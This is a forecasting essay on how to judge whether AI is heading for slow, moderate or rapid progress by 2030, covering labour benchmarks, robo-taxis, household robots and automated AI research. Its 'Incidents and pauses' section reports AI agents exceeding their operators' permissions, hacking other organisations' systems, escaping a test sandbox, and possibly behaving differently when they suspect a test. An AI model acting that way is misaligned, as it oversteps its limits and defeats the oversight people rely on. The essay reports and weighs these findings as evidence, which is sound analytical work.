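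Other evidence from real work is less encouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index* reports a September survey of 144 American digital freelancers, in which 36.6% said clients had asked them to fix or finish AI-produced work. The sample is small, but it suggests that some buyers learn they still need a person only after they have tried AI.

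Progress could also be gradual enough for forecasters to follow. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of AI's performance on text-based job tasks. They mostly found broad, continuous improvement, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Fable 5.2's lead on the Remote Labor Index looks more like a jump, although that index covers much more than text.

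Customer service has no comparable public measure. In the slow scenario, AI resolves most complaints alongside a human team, and in the moderate one, a company can replace nearly the whole team. In the rapid scenario, no human agent does better than AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant handled two thirds of its customer chats, but the company resumed recruiting human agents in 2025. A count of handled chats also includes those in which the customer gave up. A better measure would be the share of complaints that stay resolved when AI and human agents receive cases at random.

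### Driverless cars and household robots

The moderate scenario requires "level 5" cars, which can drive anywhere in their region whenever a typically skilled driver could. Under the definition that Karger and colleagues gave respondents, such a car may stop for floods or a white-out, but it can't be limited to the towns its maker has prepared for.

Waymo's taxis are designed to operate only within set service areas. In 2025 they carried passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Adding more cities increases trips, but the service still has boundaries. One company offering rides on any ordinary road in the country would matter more for the scenarios than a tenfold increase in cars inside existing boundaries.

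The rapid scenario also requires cars that can go off-road and are on average 99.9% safer than human drivers, meaning they have one thousandth as many accidents. A service with 90% fewer accidents than human drivers would still have to cut its remaining accidents by a factor of 100. Human drivers would sometimes hit even a perfect robo-taxi, so it might miss the target until most cars drive themselves.

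Nobody could confirm from deaths alone by 2030 that a car was 1,000 times safer. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so such a car would have one per 100 billion. A fleet would have to drive about 300 billion miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was that safe. At 50,000 miles per car a year, the 104,000 cars that one LEAP expert projected for the end of 2030 would take almost 60 years to drive that far. Injuries are more common, so comparing injury rates would take less time, but the panel will probably rely on a general impression of safety.

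Household robots have further to go. When the robot maker 1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it offered remote human operators to guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. A person is still doing much of the work on those chores, whereas even in the slow scenario robots need only occasional guidance.

Karger and colleagues also asked about a stricter standard. A robot on sale by the end of 2030 would have to do at least four of five chores (the dishwasher, the laundry, unloading groceries, basic cooking and vacuuming) as well as the median person, and succeed in more than 99% of attempts. If emptying a dishwasher means moving 40 items, a robot that handles each item correctly 99% of the time will finish the whole load without a mistake only 67% of the time. To succeed with 99% of loads, it can make only about one mistake per 4,000 items, so a video of a robot putting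 away one plate is almost no evidence of whether it is that reliable.

General AI models could speed up robotics if software is the main obstacle. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control physical robots on tasks it never trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Anthropic says the model also beat most systems built specifically for robots on a public test with a simulated two-arm robot. But Anthropic chose the demonstrations, and a simulation can leave out physical problems such as wet plates and worn motors.

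The panel's judgment largely determines how much of the 14% depends on robots. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI's cognitive abilities fit the rapid scenario by the end of 2030. If they do, she gives robots a 20% chance of keeping up. If both happen, the panel chooses "rapid" 95% of the time. The table varies how often the panel would choose "rapid" if robots lag, and shows how good news about robots would change her estimate.

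| Chance of "rapid" if robots lag | Probability of rapid progress | If robots have a 50% chance of keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 13% |
| 45% | 14% | 18% |
| 80% | 21% | 22% |

In the middle row, about two thirds of the 14% comes from futures in which robots lag. A forecaster who thinks the panel would overlook poor robots can mostly ignore news about robots, but one who thinks the panel would require good robots should almost double her estimate after good news about them.

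### AI research done by AI

Automated AI research could make every other item happen sooner, but most of the evidence comes from the companies doing it. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks. For example, if agents complete 70 of 100 tasks and people intervene in 40 of those, only 30 of the 100 succeed unaided.

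Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The share doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, the work overall would go 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from helping people do the other 74% faster.

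METR's November assessment supports that picture, since it implies a speed-up of about 1.7, mainly from AI assisting researchers. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. The two findings do not clearly conflict, because METR's overall estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling and its range extends well below and well above 2.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a later year of ordinary progress would look like an acceleration.

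Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for chips or a colleague's decision.

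Some of the acceleration was already public before METR's report. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A forecaster who had read that documentation needed to revise her estimate less than one who still expected a speed-up of 1.2 times.

Specialists also disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, had not crossed its threshold for automated research. thezvi's *Fable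 and Mythos 5.2* argues that the company can't be confident of this after METR's findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Open-ended research is a harder test because it requires deciding what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another company's model on one of the papers ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models might do better. But the agents fell short on research judgment, which benchmarks of well-defined tasks hardly measure.

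AI's best results in other sciences also start from questions that people had already asked. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 completed, largely by itself, a calculation about black holes that physicists had left unfinished since 2003 because it took too much work. This goes beyond the literature reviews described in the slow scenario. The rapid scenario would require similar results in fields where answers depend on experiments, such as cancer treatment.

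### Incidents and pauses

During 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their operators' permissions several times, and some broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents are evidence of capability, because the agents overcame real defences that nobody had simplified for a test. They are also evidence against reliability, because a freelancer who broke into another company's server to finish a job would not meet any professional standard.

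The incidents don't help much to distinguish rapid from moderate progress, since agents that can hack but don't respect limits could appear in either case. A fall in such behaviour without a loss of ability would be more informative, because the scenarios require both skill and reliability.

Anthropic has reported such a fall. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment), and most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

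Agents seldom face this strong a temptation in ordinary work. If they faced it in one task in 1,000, then at these rates Mythos 5 would commit 390 violations per million tasks and Mythos 5.2 would commit 31. A company running millions of tasks would still have to watch for violations. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the new models suspected a test more often than earlier ones did, and they may behave differently when they don't suspect one.

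The incidents also slowed development. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, but Donald Trump and the head of Nvidia opposed it.

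There was no general halt by November. Epoch AI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had made a newer model available at least to testers. This doesn't show when OpenAI trained the model or whether every part of its pause has ended. Anthropic finished training runs in August or September and again in September or October, according to The Indian Express, and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

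Short pauses have little effect on a forecast for 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress by the end of 2030 a 14% chance, and 4 of those percentage points come from futures in which it arrives during 2030, spread evenly over the year. A three-month delay would push one of those points past the deadline and lower her estimate to 13%, and a one-year delay would lower it to 10%. An incident serious enough to bring binding limits on training would change the forecast far more than the pauses so far.

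### Results to look for by the end of 2027

The next table ranks five possible results by how much more likely each would be if AI were heading for rapid rather than moderate progress. The likelihoods are illustrative judgments, and the last two columns combine them with the economists' average probabilities for the three scenarios.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Likelihood if slow / moderate / rapid | 14% becomes, if it happens | 14% becomes, if it doesn't |
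|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes a year-long project in an experimental science within weeks, and an outside laboratory confirms the result | 1% / 5% / 30% | 60% | 11% |
| A household robot on sale does four of the five chores reliably and unaided in unfamiliar homes | 1% / 4% / 16% | 50% | 12% |
| Outside assessors find that AI speeds up research at least threefold at two companies | 4% / 15% / 50% | 45% | 8% |
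| Driverless taxis operate across a whole country in ordinary bad weather | 1% / 8% / 20% | 40% | 12% |
| The best score on the Remote Labor Index reaches 80% | 25% / 70% / 90% | 23% | 3% |

The scientific result comes first in the table because only the rapid scenario describes research that fast. A single selected success would be weaker evidence than the table implies. A laboratory could strengthen the evidence by announcing its projects in advance and publishing the failures too.

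The Remote Labor Index comes last, although its score has changed the most in the past year. A score of 80% would mostly be evidence against slow progress. But a score still near 50% at the end of 2027 would be a strong reason to lower the estimate, because rapid progress by 2030 would then require a sudden change in work that AI already does fairly well. The robot and car results would be strong evidence if they occurred, but their absence would hardly matter, because few people expect either by 2027 even if rapid progress is coming.

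Faster AI research would make all the other results more likely. A forecaster who has already raised her estimate to 45% after seeing a threefold speed-up should therefore react less to a new scientific result than the table suggests. Evidence that research has not sped up would have to come from outside assessors who can see the companies' unreleased models, because a company that does not release its best systems could look slower than it is.
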